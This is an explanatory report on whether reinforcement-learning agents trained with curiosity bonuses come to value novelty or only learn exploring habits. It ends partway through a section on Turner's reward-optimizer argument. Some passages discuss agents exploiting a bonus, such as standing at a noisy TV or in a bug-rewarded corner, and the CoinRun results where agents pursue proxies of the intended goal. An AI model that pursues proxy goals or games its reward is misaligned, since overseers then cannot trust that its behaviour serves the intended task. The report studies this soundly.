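# Whether agents trained with a curiosity bonus come to value novelty or only learn habits of exploring

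## How a curiosity bonus trains an agent

A curiosity bonus is extra reward that a reinforcement learning agent receives during training for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. Researchers add one when the task's own rewards are too rare for the agent to learn from. The idea goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 papers on curiosity and boredom in "model-building" neural controllers. Curiosity bonuses have been common since about 2016 in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error.

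Agents trained with a curiosity bonus explore mazes from end to end and get through video game levels where the game itself gives no reward. What drives this behaviour after training is much less clear. The agent may have come to value novelty, so that it chooses actions because it expects them to lead to something new, and would choose others if that expectation changed. Or it may have learned habits, such as going down corridors and through doors, that make it explore whether or not there is anything new to find. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the bonus affects the network, and so how reinforcement learning works in general.

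### Agents, policies and critics

An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated maze. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. Some policies take only the current observation as input, often the last few frames of a game stacked together, while others also carry a memory from step to step. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a lost game or a time limit.

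Training changes the network's weights so that the policy collects more reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some point onward, and the value $V(s)$ of a state $s$ is the average return the current policy would collect from that state. This value is not known in advance, so a critic, which is either a second network or a second output of the same network, learns to estimate it.

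The critic estimates the value of each state, which serves as the baseline for judging actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the advantage of an action as the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

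### Why sparse reward led to a bonus

The rule cannot improve the agent's behavior when every reward is zero. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls rewards dense when they follow almost every action, and sparse when they come only after a long sequence of specific actions. Its example of a sparse task is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player moves between trap-filled rooms and scores only by finding objects or reaching an exit. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random gets the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million.

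A designer can add rewards by hand for intermediate progress, but this easily goes wrong. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of learning to win. In a maze, the designer could reward each step along the shortest path to the exit, but Aubret and colleagues point out that computing that path already amounts to solving the navigation problem.

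A curiosity bonus needs no such knowledge of the task. The training code computes a number for each step, high when the step led somewhere unfamiliar, and adds it to the task reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{bonus}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers typically train agents on the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus, but measure performance on the task reward alone.

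A curiosity bonus can determine whether an agent learns a task at all. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, placed an agent in a nine-room 3D maze from the game Doom, with a single reward about 350 well-chosen steps from the start. Without a bonus, the agent never succeeded. With one, it reached a perfect score in 66% of the runs. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with only the bonus and no task reward. In roughly three quarters of the Atari games, the better version of their agent still collected more game points than random play. They suggest that game designers lay out their levels so that new sights and points tend to come together. This overlap helps training but makes it hard to tell later whether an agent is seeking new sights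 or points.

### Three ways to compute the bonus

**Visit counts.** The simplest bonus keeps a tally $N(s)$ of how often the agent has been in each state and pays

$$r^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the first visit to a place earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Fewer visits mean a place is less familiar, and the square root is used because uncertainty about an estimate shrinks at that rate as samples accumulate. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trace a bonus of this form to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008. A plain tally fails on images because hardly any frame of a game recurs exactly. Bellemare and colleagues therefore fitted a model that assigns a probability to each frame, and calculated a "pseudo-count" from how much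 that probability rises after one more sighting. A large relative rise means that the frame was rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

**Forward-model error.** Here a second network tries to predict what the agent's action will lead to, and the bonus is the size of its mistake. Pathak and colleagues use

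$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of the next state, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction of it, and $\eta$ is a scaling constant. The intuition is that predictions are poor where the agent has little experience. The compression matters, because predicting raw pixels would reward the agent for watching leaves move in the wind. To get rid of the leaves, Pathak and colleagues train $\phi$ on a different problem, that of inferring from two successive states which action the agent took in between. Whatever has no bearing on that inference tends to drop out of the description.

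**Random network distillation.** Burda and colleagues do away with predicting the future. They take a neural network $f$ with random weights, freeze it, and train another network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output on the observations that the agent meets:

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \big\|\hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The output of $f$ has no meaning in itself, but $\hat f$ matches it well on the kinds of observation it has been trained on and badly on others, so the error roughly measures how unfamiliar an observation is. Agents trained with this bonus alone, without the game score, found more than half of the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

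In each case, the bonus signal that the code computes is distinct from the novelty it is meant to measure. Prediction error can be high because the predictor has had too little data, which is the case the bonus is meant to detect. It can also be high because the outcome is random, because the predictor lacks information or capacity, or because its training has gone badly. Burda and colleagues list all four causes and design their method to remove two of them, random outcomes and the predictor's lack of information or capacity.

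### New in the agent's lifetime, or new in this episode

With a lifelong bonus, anything the agent has encountered during training counts as old. The three formulas above work this way in their usual form, and the bonus for any given place shrinks toward zero as training goes on. The drawback, according to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, is that once a room no longer yields a bonus, the agent has no reason to return, even if an unexplored door leads out of it.

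An episodic bonus depends on a memory that is empty at the start of each episode and fills up as the agent moves. The agent therefore receives the full bonus the first time it enters a room in an episode, even if it visited that room in thousands of earlier ones. *Never Give Up* computes an episodic bonus from the similarity between the current state and those already in the episode's memory, then multiplies it by a lifelong factor between 1 and 5, taken from random network distillation. Because this factor never drops below 1, the episodic bonus persists throughout training.

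Whether a lifelong or an episodic bonus works better depends on the environment. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compares a lifelong bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with an episodic bonus that is 1 on the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. It tests them in a chain of rooms whose layout can vary between episodes, and in one case the lifelong bonus fails while the episodic one succeeds. This might happen if $N$ counts visits to grid positions, for example, because the agent may have already visited the same positions in earlier layouts and so get only a small bonus for exploring a new one.

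A lifelong bonus rewards an agent most for finding things it has never encountered. Under an episodic bonus, an agent can earn high reward by visiting the same familiar rooms in every episode, as long as it does not revisit a room within an episode. If such an agent came to value novelty, it might value only what is new within the current episode.

The literature also uses "episodic" for a separate choice, which is whether an agent's return stops at "game over". Burda and colleagues call their returns "non-episodic" because future bonuses still count after the agent dies and the game restarts, regardless of how long the novelty memory lasts. The only penalty for dying is then a return to the familiar opening screen, where the agent earns little bonus, and in their large-scale study curiosity-trained agents did learn to avoid dying.

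### The noisy TV

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known flaw. If the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can keep collecting a bonus by standing in front of it, because no amount of practice makes the next frame predictable. A coin toss causes the same problem. Suppose the bonus is the surprise $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of 0.5, so every toss yields a bonus of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, no matter how many tosses came before. More generally, the average bonus under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, which is the randomness that remains when there is nothing left to learn.

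Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in their large-scale study by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if training ran long enough. The same problem appeared without a television in Montezuma's Revenge, which the experimenters had set to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. An agent rewarded for forward-model error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict which side of the boundary its next step would land on. Its final mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no bonus and 8,152 with random network distillation.

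Pathak's compressed description offers partial protection against noise. When Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise, their agent still solved the maze, because the noise told the network nothing about the agent's actions. A television with a remote control is harder to filter out, since its picture depends on the agent's actions. Random network distillation instead uses a frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input, so there is always a right answer to learn. Even so, an environment that keeps producing new images can look new indefinitely. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls change colour at every step to illustrate this problem with novelty bonuses in general.

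A more principled remedy is to reward the agent for what it learns rather than for what it fails to predict. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) study bonuses equal to information gain, which is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. They prove that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain of the environment's dynamics and rewards, so the agent would then stop receiving a bonus for watching static on a screen.

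The field's founding methods, published from 2016 to 2018, are still in use. The December 2025 version of Murphy's overview covers counts, random network distillation and Pathak's module, along with information gain and newer related methods such as BYOL-Explore, which replaces the frozen random target with a learned one. New variants are also still appearing. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) trains the predictor to match samples from a normal distribution around the target network's output, to make the bonus more consistent.

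### One update, step by step

Suppose an agent stands at a junction and can go left or right. Its policy has one adjustable score for each action, both currently 0, and a softmax converts them into probabilities of 0.5 each. The agent happens to go right and enters a room for the fourth time in training. There is no task reward, but with a count bonus and $\beta = 1$, the training code records a reward of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$.

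The next step is the advantage. Say the critic puts the junction at 0.28 and the room at 0.20, and the discount factor is 0.9. A standard one-step estimate adds the reward to the discounted value of the new state and subtracts the value of the old one:

$$A = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.28 = 0.40$$

Going right turned out better than the critic had predicted, by an advantage of 0.40. The policy-gradient rule changes the scores to make the chosen action more probable, in proportion to the advantage. With two actions at even odds and a learning rate of 1 (far too large in practice, but convenient here), the score for right rises by $0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and the score for left falls by the same amount. The probability of going right is now $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60. The critic is updated from the same error, and at a learning rate of 0.5 its estimate for the junction rises from 0.28 to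 0.48.

Now suppose that other visits raise the room's count to 24 and, for simplicity, that nothing else changes. The agent goes right again, and this twenty-fifth visit earns a bonus of 0.2. The advantage is $0.2 + 0.18 - 0.48 = -0.10$, so the probability of going right falls back slightly. The table compares these two updates with what the first would have been with no bonus and the same critic.

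| Update | Bonus | Advantage | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth visit, with bonus | 0.5 | +0.40 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Fourth visit, no bonus | 0 | −0.10 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| Twenty-fifth visit, with bonus | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.60 → 0.58 |

Real systems do this in large batches. In the standard set-up of Burda and colleagues, 128 copies of the game each run for 128 steps, the code calculates bonuses and advantages for the whole batch, and the optimizer makes 16 small adjustments to the policy. This cycle repeats 30,000 times, for a total of 480,000 adjustments. The network that produces the bonus trains on the same experience, so the bonuses change while the policy is still adjusting to them.

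The update would have been the same if the 0.5 had been a reward for picking up a coin instead of a curiosity bonus. Burda and colleagues keep separate critics for task reward and bonus, but they add the two advantages before updating the policy, so the policy is trained on a single sum.

### What remains when the bonus is gone

In this set-up, the policy never receives the bonus as an input. In the published procedure for random network distillation, the policy chooses an action from the state alone. The code computes the bonus afterwards, and the bonus affects the policy only through the advantage. Pathak and colleagues also describe their agent as two subsystems, a reward generator and a policy. Developers can therefore run the policy by itself, as Pathak and colleagues did when they tested a trained policy on unfamiliar levels of Super Mario Bros. with no further learning. A policy deployed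 this way normally neither receives nor computes the bonus.

The *Never Give Up* agent is an exception because it does get its previous bonus as an input. Without that input, a bonus that depends on the agent's history is hard to predict from the screen. The agent also takes $\beta$ as an input, so an operator can ask for purely task-driven behaviour by setting it to zero. Agents that plan, like those of Caron and colleagues, can use the bonus directly to compare possible futures before choosing an action. The critic is a less obvious exception. In Pathak's agent, one shared network outputs both the value estimate and the action probabilities, so training the value estimate to predict bonuses also shapes the features used to pick actions. Those features may keep some trace of where the bonus used to be, though that trace also came from weight updates.

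If training had stopped just after the first update in the example, the agent would go right at that junction 60% of the time on both its fifth visit and its five-thousandth, unless memory or some other cue let it tell the visits apart. The update didn't require the network to represent the room as new, but the network could have learned to do so if that helped predict where the next bonus would come from. After several hundred thousand such updates, the policy explores well and the bonus is gone. What has the network learned from them?

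## Five things an exploring agent might be doing

Suppose developers freeze a trained policy's weights, remove the curiosity bonus and put the agent in a maze it has never seen. It reaches a junction where it went left earlier in the episode, and this time it takes the right corridor, which it has not yet visited. At least five explanations fit. The agent may expect the bonus signal to be high on the right. It may go there because the corridor is new. It may have noticed a door at the far end, and pursue doors because doors and novelty occurred together in training. It may be looking for the exit, having failed to find it on the left. Or the sight of the junction may trigger a right turn, without any expectation about where it leads.

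We can't tell these explanations apart by looking at the turn or the bonus the agent would have earned for it, because both are the same in every case. The explanations differ in what the agent would do if, for example, it had already seen the right-hand corridor or already knew where the exit was.

### How psychologists separate habits from goals

Researchers who study animal learning faced the same problem with rats that press a lever for food. A rat may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues distinguished the two by changing how much the rat wanted the food. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure. The experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of the food,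 then gives it the lever again but withholds the food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the result. If the rat immediately presses less, the action was goal-directed. If it keeps pressing, the experimenter counts the action as a habit, meaning a response that a stimulus triggers regardless of how desirable the outcome currently is. The paper's everyday example of a habit is a driver who means to go to a new office but turns left at the crossroads towards the old one.

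Worth is only half of the criterion. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds both to changes in the value of its consequences and to changes in the causal link between the action and those consequences. In symbols, a goal-directed agent scores an action $a$ by

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, U(o)$$

where $h$ is what the agent has observed so far, $P(o \mid h, a)$ is the probability it gives to outcome $o$ if it takes the action, and $U(o)$ is what that outcome is worth to it now. A habit's score depends only on the action and a cue, $\text{score}(a) = w(\text{cue}, a)$. Feeding the rat lowers $U$, and disconnecting the lever from the food dispenser changes $P$. Either change alters the goal-directed score at once, provided the rat knows of it, while the habit keeps its score until further training changes $w$.

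An agent meets the criterion if its choices shift as though it were computing this sum, whether or not its network does so explicitly. An agent "represents" something, in an equally modest sense, if part of its internal state varies with that thing and its actions depend on that part.

An agent can have a value function without valuing anything in Dickinson's sense. The critic's value estimate is a prediction of return learned from past rewards, and it may not change when the worth of an outcome does. Balleine and Dezfouli note that researchers commonly use "model-free" learning, which relies on such stored predictions, as their mathematical model of habit. But a model-free algorithm may train a network with memory whose choices do follow changed expectations, so the type of algorithm isn't enough to tell whether the policy is habitual.

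### The five explanations in detail

An agent values the bonus signal if it chooses actions for the sake of the number that the training code computes, whatever that number tracks. Suppose a bug in the code gives a high bonus in one familiar corner. An agent that valued the signal and knew of the bug would go and stand in that corner, and it would lose interest in a building full of unseen rooms once it expected no further bonus for exploring them. To behave like this, it must represent the signal as distinct from novelty. It might do so because the signal is one of its inputs, as in the *Never Give Up* agent, or because it knows that a training process exists and how that process assigns reward.

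Something is new only relative to what the agent has already encountered, so an agent that values novelty needs a record of those encounters, over its lifetime or in the current episode, and some idea of which actions lead beyond them. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between the state of the environment, which can recur, and the state of the learner's knowledge, which each observation changes. Novelty also differs from rewards like food because finding it uses it up. A hungry rat keeps returning to a lever that delivers food, but a room stops being new once the agent has looked around it. An agent that values novelty should therefore stop exploring when it expects to find nothing new within reach, and start again if a new area opens up.

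A network can detect a correlate of novelty, such as a door, more easily than novelty itself. A door is visible in a single frame, whereas working out whether a room is new requires a comparison with the past. Ady and colleagues also give a reason to expect that training will favour correlates. A bonus can reward a state only after the agent has observed it, when it is no longer new, so the reward becomes associated with the thing observed and not with novelty. This is true of any single reward, but over thousands of rewards, the rewarded states may have little in common except that they were new when the agent reached them. A network able to detect that common feature could learn to associate it with reward. The argument therefore shows that valuing novelty requires generalising across many cases, but not that it is impossible.

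An agent that pursues a correlate of novelty, such as doors, is still goal-directed. If someone blocks its usual way to a door, it looks for another. Unlike an agent that values novelty, it would ignore an unexplored passage without a door, and it might go back and forth through the same familiar door all day.

Instrumental exploration serves some other goal, and a small calculation shows when it pays. An agent has to reach an exit and knows a route of 10 steps. An unexplored corridor has a 30% chance of getting there in 4 steps. Otherwise it is a dead end, and going in and out costs 4 steps before the agent takes the known route. For a single trip, trying the corridor takes on average

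$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 14 = 11 \text{ steps}$$

which is worse than 10, so an agent that cares only about speed should leave the corridor alone. If it has to make the trip twice, trying the corridor first takes on average $0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 24 = 19.2$ steps, against 20 for the known route, and exploring is now worthwhile. The corridor is equally new in both cases. An agent that values novelty would be drawn to it either way, although it might weigh that pull against the cost.

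An exploratory habit needs only a cue to trigger it. "At a junction, turn right" is enough to produce a lot of exploration in many mazes, and so is "when a door is in view, go through it". An agent following the second rule acts much like one that values doors, but the rule doesn't make it look for another route when the usual path is blocked. The habit also continues for as long as its cues keep appearing, even in a maze the agent has already explored a hundred times.

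| Explanation | What the agent must represent | What would make it stop exploring |
|---|---|---|
| It values the bonus signal | The signal or its source, as distinct from newness | Expecting no more bonus, even with new rooms in reach |
| It values novelty | What it has already encountered, and which actions lead beyond it | Expecting nothing new within reach |
| It values correlates of novelty | The feature, such as a door, and ways to reach it | Having no such feature in reach, even if unseen places remain |
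| It explores as a means to another goal | The other goal, what it does not know, and how finding out would help | Reaching the goal, or expecting the search to cost more than it brings |
| It runs exploratory habits | The cues that trigger its responses | Losing the cues, or further training |

An agent can do several of these at once. If its policy outputs probabilities, it also wanders somewhat by chance. This wandering doesn't depend on what the agent expects, so it counts as habit here.

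### CoinRun, where training left the goal open

In a well-studied case from reinforcement learning, agents' behaviour fitted several goals at once. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so seeking the coin, heading for the wall and just moving right all earned the same reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

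That result ruled out the coin as the agent's goal, but not reaching the end wall or moving right. To separate these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's value estimates, however, peaked just in front of the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was in view. The same training run had given the policy and the critic different proxies for the coin. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have been wrong, and the same could happen with a curiosity-trained agent, whose critic might predict high returns from unseen rooms while its policy simply goes through doors.

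If doors, corridors or rightward movement usually lead to new places, an agent trained with a curiosity bonus may learn to pursue them instead of novelty. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that come up more often. In a version of their keys-and-chests game with more keys than the agents needed, agents that had been rewarded only for opening chests kept collecting keys. Such results come from agents trained on task reward without a curiosity bonus. They make it a serious possibility that agents trained with a bonus learn to pursue correlates of novelty, but they don't show how often this happens.

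It is harder to say whether "move right" is a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues treat it as one, and they offer a formal test of whether a path came from an agent pursuing some reward function or from some fixed policy, which they call a device. In a small grid world, the test gave a policy that always went to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. It gave 0.0674 to a policy that had memorised a single route and got stuck when the experimenters moved the starting point. The test separates competent steering from rote repetition, but it does not apply Dickinson's criterion. A lookup table of the correct move for every square would trace the same paths as a planner and get the same score, even though changing the destination's worth would not affect its moves. By the animal-learning definition, an agent that runs right and jumps at obstacles may have no goal.

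Success rates can mislead as well. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained with the coin at the right still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. A modified agent, which kept learning in the test levels without any reward information, gave much clearer evidence of interest in coins by going back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Claims about curiosity need the same comparison with a baseline and the same attention to specific behavior. Covering 90% of a maze shows little unless we know how much an agent wandering blindly covers in the same time, and going back to a missed side passage is better evidence than a high total.

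More varied training can settle the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at finding it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to follow it anywhere. The counterpart for curiosity would be training mazes in which many doors lead back to familiar rooms and many new places have no door. No standard benchmark was built to provide such mazes.

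### Useful curiosity and curiosity for its own sake

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an intelligent machine can explore without being curious as humans are. He distinguishes curiosity as something people care about for its own sake, as a drive that evolution used to produce adaptive behaviour, and as a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until it has an explanation. Soares argues that this doesn't imply the AI will care about curiosity for its own sake, and he suspects that it won't. He compares this to survival. A robot with no fear of death can still avoid walking in front of trucks because it has worked out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked.

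Soares argues that what this report calls instrumental exploration can look like valuing novelty, so the usefulness of exploring doesn't show that an agent values what is new. A curiosity bonus could lead an agent to value novelty in another way, because it rewards new states directly, whether or not they are useful. The bonus resembles the evolved drive Soares describes, in that designers add it to get behaviour they want for other reasons. But unlike a human drive, which lasts for life, the bonus normally ends with training, and his distinction does not cover how it affects the agent after that.

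One commenter on the post objected that powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default, because such drives effectively supplement reward and let a system improve through self-play. This is a good reason to expect developers to keep using curiosity bonuses, but it gives little evidence about whether the resulting policies will value novelty or merely explore well.

The pseudonymous writer gwern took Soares's side in a longer reply about when curiosity emerges. He argued that training produces curiosity, like any other capability, if it increases reward and not otherwise. The environment must contain things the agent can't know in advance, but be predictable enough that some of what it learns is useful later. The agent must be able to act on what it finds, remember it, and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of finding it. If any one of these conditions is missing,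 curiosity stops being useful. The two-trip calculation above illustrates the lifespan condition, since the corridor was worth exploring only if the agent would use it again.

Gwern also describes ways of exploring that involve no curious individuals. In a large population of agents that share their experience, each agent could act on a different hypothesis, however badly it turned out, and the population would learn from both the survivors and the failures. An agent trained across many simulated worlds might gather information optimally and look curious to an observer, yet it "places zero intrinsic value on information" and would not investigate unless doing so increased its expected reward.

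His conditions describe agents that must get their reward from a task. A curiosity bonus rewards an agent as soon as it reaches a new state, so the agent doesn't need a long life or a use for what it learned to make exploring worthwhile. Training can therefore teach exploration where the task alone never would, and that exploration has less need to serve another goal. But a bonus can't by itself give a policy the memory to tell which places are new.

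Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009) distinguishes exploring as a means to a goal from wanting novelty for its own sake. Any agent that can improve its methods has to divide its effort between searching for better ones and using the best it has. He argues that this doesn't mean every rational agent will get bored now and then and go exploring. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, for example, would at first devote a great deal of effort to finding more efficient methods. As the search yielded less, it would search less, and it would go on using the best known method indefinitely. In his view, humans began to seek novelty because it helped their ancestors, but now want a steady supply of it for its own sake, and would want it even if they had already found the best game in the world.

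The essay also raises the question of what kind of novelty an agent might value. People do not tire of breathing, and they are not satisfied by a game stage that repeats with slightly different colours. They want new things at a middle level, where there is something to learn. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with a narrower idea of sameness, for whom a change in the shade of the pixels is enough. An agent trained in a maze whose walls keep changing colour, with a bonus computed from raw images, might come to resemble those aliens. It could actually value novelty and still find it indefinitely in a single room whose colours kept changing.

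Human novelty seeking can also be interpreted in more than one way. A commenter on the essay thought that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that when they do want a new car or a promotion, they want it as a sign of status. If so, their interest in new things is instrumental. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker illustrates the difference between exploring for gain and valuing novelty, though it is a thought experiment and not evidence about trained networks. Calculated exploration tapers off as the expected gain falls, while an appetite for novelty persists after exploring has stopped being useful.

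### A wall-follower, a map and a switch

A robot that keeps its left hand on the wall will visit every room in many mazes. It stores nothing about where it has been, so it can't value novelty, and the table classifies its behavior as a routine. Strictly, a habit is learned and this routine may be built in, but both are classified the same way when the criterion is whether the behavior depends on its outcome. The robot will look curious when it enters a new room that opens off the wall, but it will never enter one built in the middle of the floor, away from the wall.

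A robot running one of the "Bug" algorithms explores as a by-product of a fixed rule that serves a goal. It heads straight for a target and follows a wall only when one is in the way. The wall-following is a routine, but if the target's coordinates change, the robot goes somewhere else. Whether the robot is following a routine or pursuing a goal can therefore depend on whether we consider a single movement or the whole journey.

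*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case. The researchers trained agents to reach given coordinates in simulated houses while sensing only their own position and movement. The agents were rewarded for getting closer to the target and reaching it, and received no curiosity bonus. They succeeded in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never entered, and spent most of their time near walls. Without memory they almost never succeeded, and their performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. From the network's internal state, the researchers could recover where the agent had been earlier in the episode, and even a rough floor plan.

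An agent needs a record of visited places to value novelty within an episode, but this network's record doesn't show that it values novelty, because an agent can use such a record simply to find its way. Wijmans and colleagues found that the network's memory keeps poor track of detours, the loops in which the agent went off course and came back. An agent heading for a target can forget these loops, but one that valued novelty would need to remember them, since the places on them are no longer new.

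That points towards instrumental exploration, though habit remains possible. In one experiment, Wijmans and colleagues gave a second network the first network's final memory and trained it on the same task. The second network took much more direct paths and rarely followed walls, which suggests that wall-following helps only when the agent lacks information. But it learned this behaviour in its own training, with that memory available from the start, so the experiment does not show that the first network would leave the wall as soon as it knew the layout. If the first network kept to the wall regardless, its wall-following would be a habit that training had instilled because it was useful, rather than something the agent did for a purpose.

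The third case is an agent that seeks novelty in some contexts and not in others, such as the *Never Give Up* agent of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, whose exploration an operator can switch off by setting the bonus weight $\beta$ to zero. Its exploratory settings also discount future rewards more heavily, with a discount factor of 0.99 at the most exploratory setting and 0.997 at the pure task setting. Dependence on context is compatible with both valuing novelty and exploring out of habit, just as a rat that presses a lever for food only when hungry is still acting for the food. The test therefore has to be made in a context where the agent explores. If the agent, with $\beta$ set high, turns away from a corridor once it has reason to think it knows what is there, it values novelty at that setting. If it enters regardless, it is exploring out of habit, and $\beta$ is one of the habit's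 cues.

A third possibility is that this agent follows the bonus signal, which it receives as an input. To find out, researchers would have to give it a high bonus in a familiar room or no bonus in a new one.

### Kind or degree

Animal behavior may not divide neatly into value and habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) calls the strict division too simple and proposes comparing how closely an action is tied to the presence of a desired outcome and to a particular context. The action counts as goal-directed if the tie to the outcome is stronger, and as habitual if the tie to the context is stronger. For example, a man who drinks beer after work to get drunk would accept a different drink with the same effect. His drinking is more habitual the more he sticks to beer at that hour regardless of what he wants from it.

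Balleine and Dezfouli argue that habit and goal-directed control work together on the same action. In some of their experiments, rats learned two actions that earned two different foods in strict alternation, so that the first food always preceded the second action. After the rats had stopped responding, the experimenters gave them the first food for free. The rats performed the action that usually came next, rather than the one that had earned the food, even if the experimenters had made that food undesirable, so the food was acting as a trigger. In a related experiment, however, the rats worked less vigorously when the outcome they were about to earn had lost its value, so selecting the action looked like habit but carrying it out depended on the goal.

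They also warn against treating a failed test for a goal as positive evidence of a habit. An animal that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have a habit, but it may also be confused or have forgotten which action leads to what. Similarly, an AI agent that re-enters a room it has seen might value novelty but have a poor memory.

The hundreds of thousands of updates behind a curiosity-trained policy are weak evidence that the policy is habitual. Watson and colleagues report that animals' behaviour becomes habitual after extensive training, but attempts to show the same in humans have mostly failed. In their own experiments, longer training made people say that their responses felt more automatic, but it did not make them less flexible when the outcomes changed value. There is no obvious reason to expect a network to resemble the animals rather than the humans, or to resemble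 either.

We can measure how much an agent explores for the sake of novelty by taking the probability that it enters a room when it has reason to expect something new there, and subtracting the probability that it enters an otherwise similar room when it has reason to expect nothing new. A pure habit scores 0, and an agent that enters only for novelty scores close to 1. An agent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.3, but this single average doesn't show whether expected novelty has a weak influence everywhere or whether the agent enters some kinds of room only for novelty and the rest out of habit.

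Dependence varies in strength, but two agents with equally strong dependence can still differ in kind because their behaviour depends on different things. One agent's choices may follow the bonus signal, another's doors and a third's newness. All three may score 0.3 in mazes where these go together, but they will behave differently once the maze separates them. A single agent's choices may also depend on different things at different levels, if it picks which wing of a building to enter by what it has not yet seen and then goes down each corridor by habit.

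## Does selecting for reward make reward the goal?

Reinforcement learning changes a network so that it collects more reward, but an agent can earn a lot of reward without choosing anything for the sake of reward. Textbooks often describe the trained agent as trying to maximise its reward. If that were true in general, an agent trained with a curiosity bonus would come to value the bonus signal.

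In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that value reward above all else. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The definition only concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without its network explicitly representing reward. With a curiosity bonus, the corresponding choice is between a familiar corner that gives the bonus and a new room that doesn't.

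### Turner's argument

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops trash into a can. Each press strengthens the computations in the robot's network that led to the behaviour, such as a rule for grabbing trash that appears in the middle of the camera's view. This makes the robot more likely to do the same thing again in similar situations. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something the robot must want.

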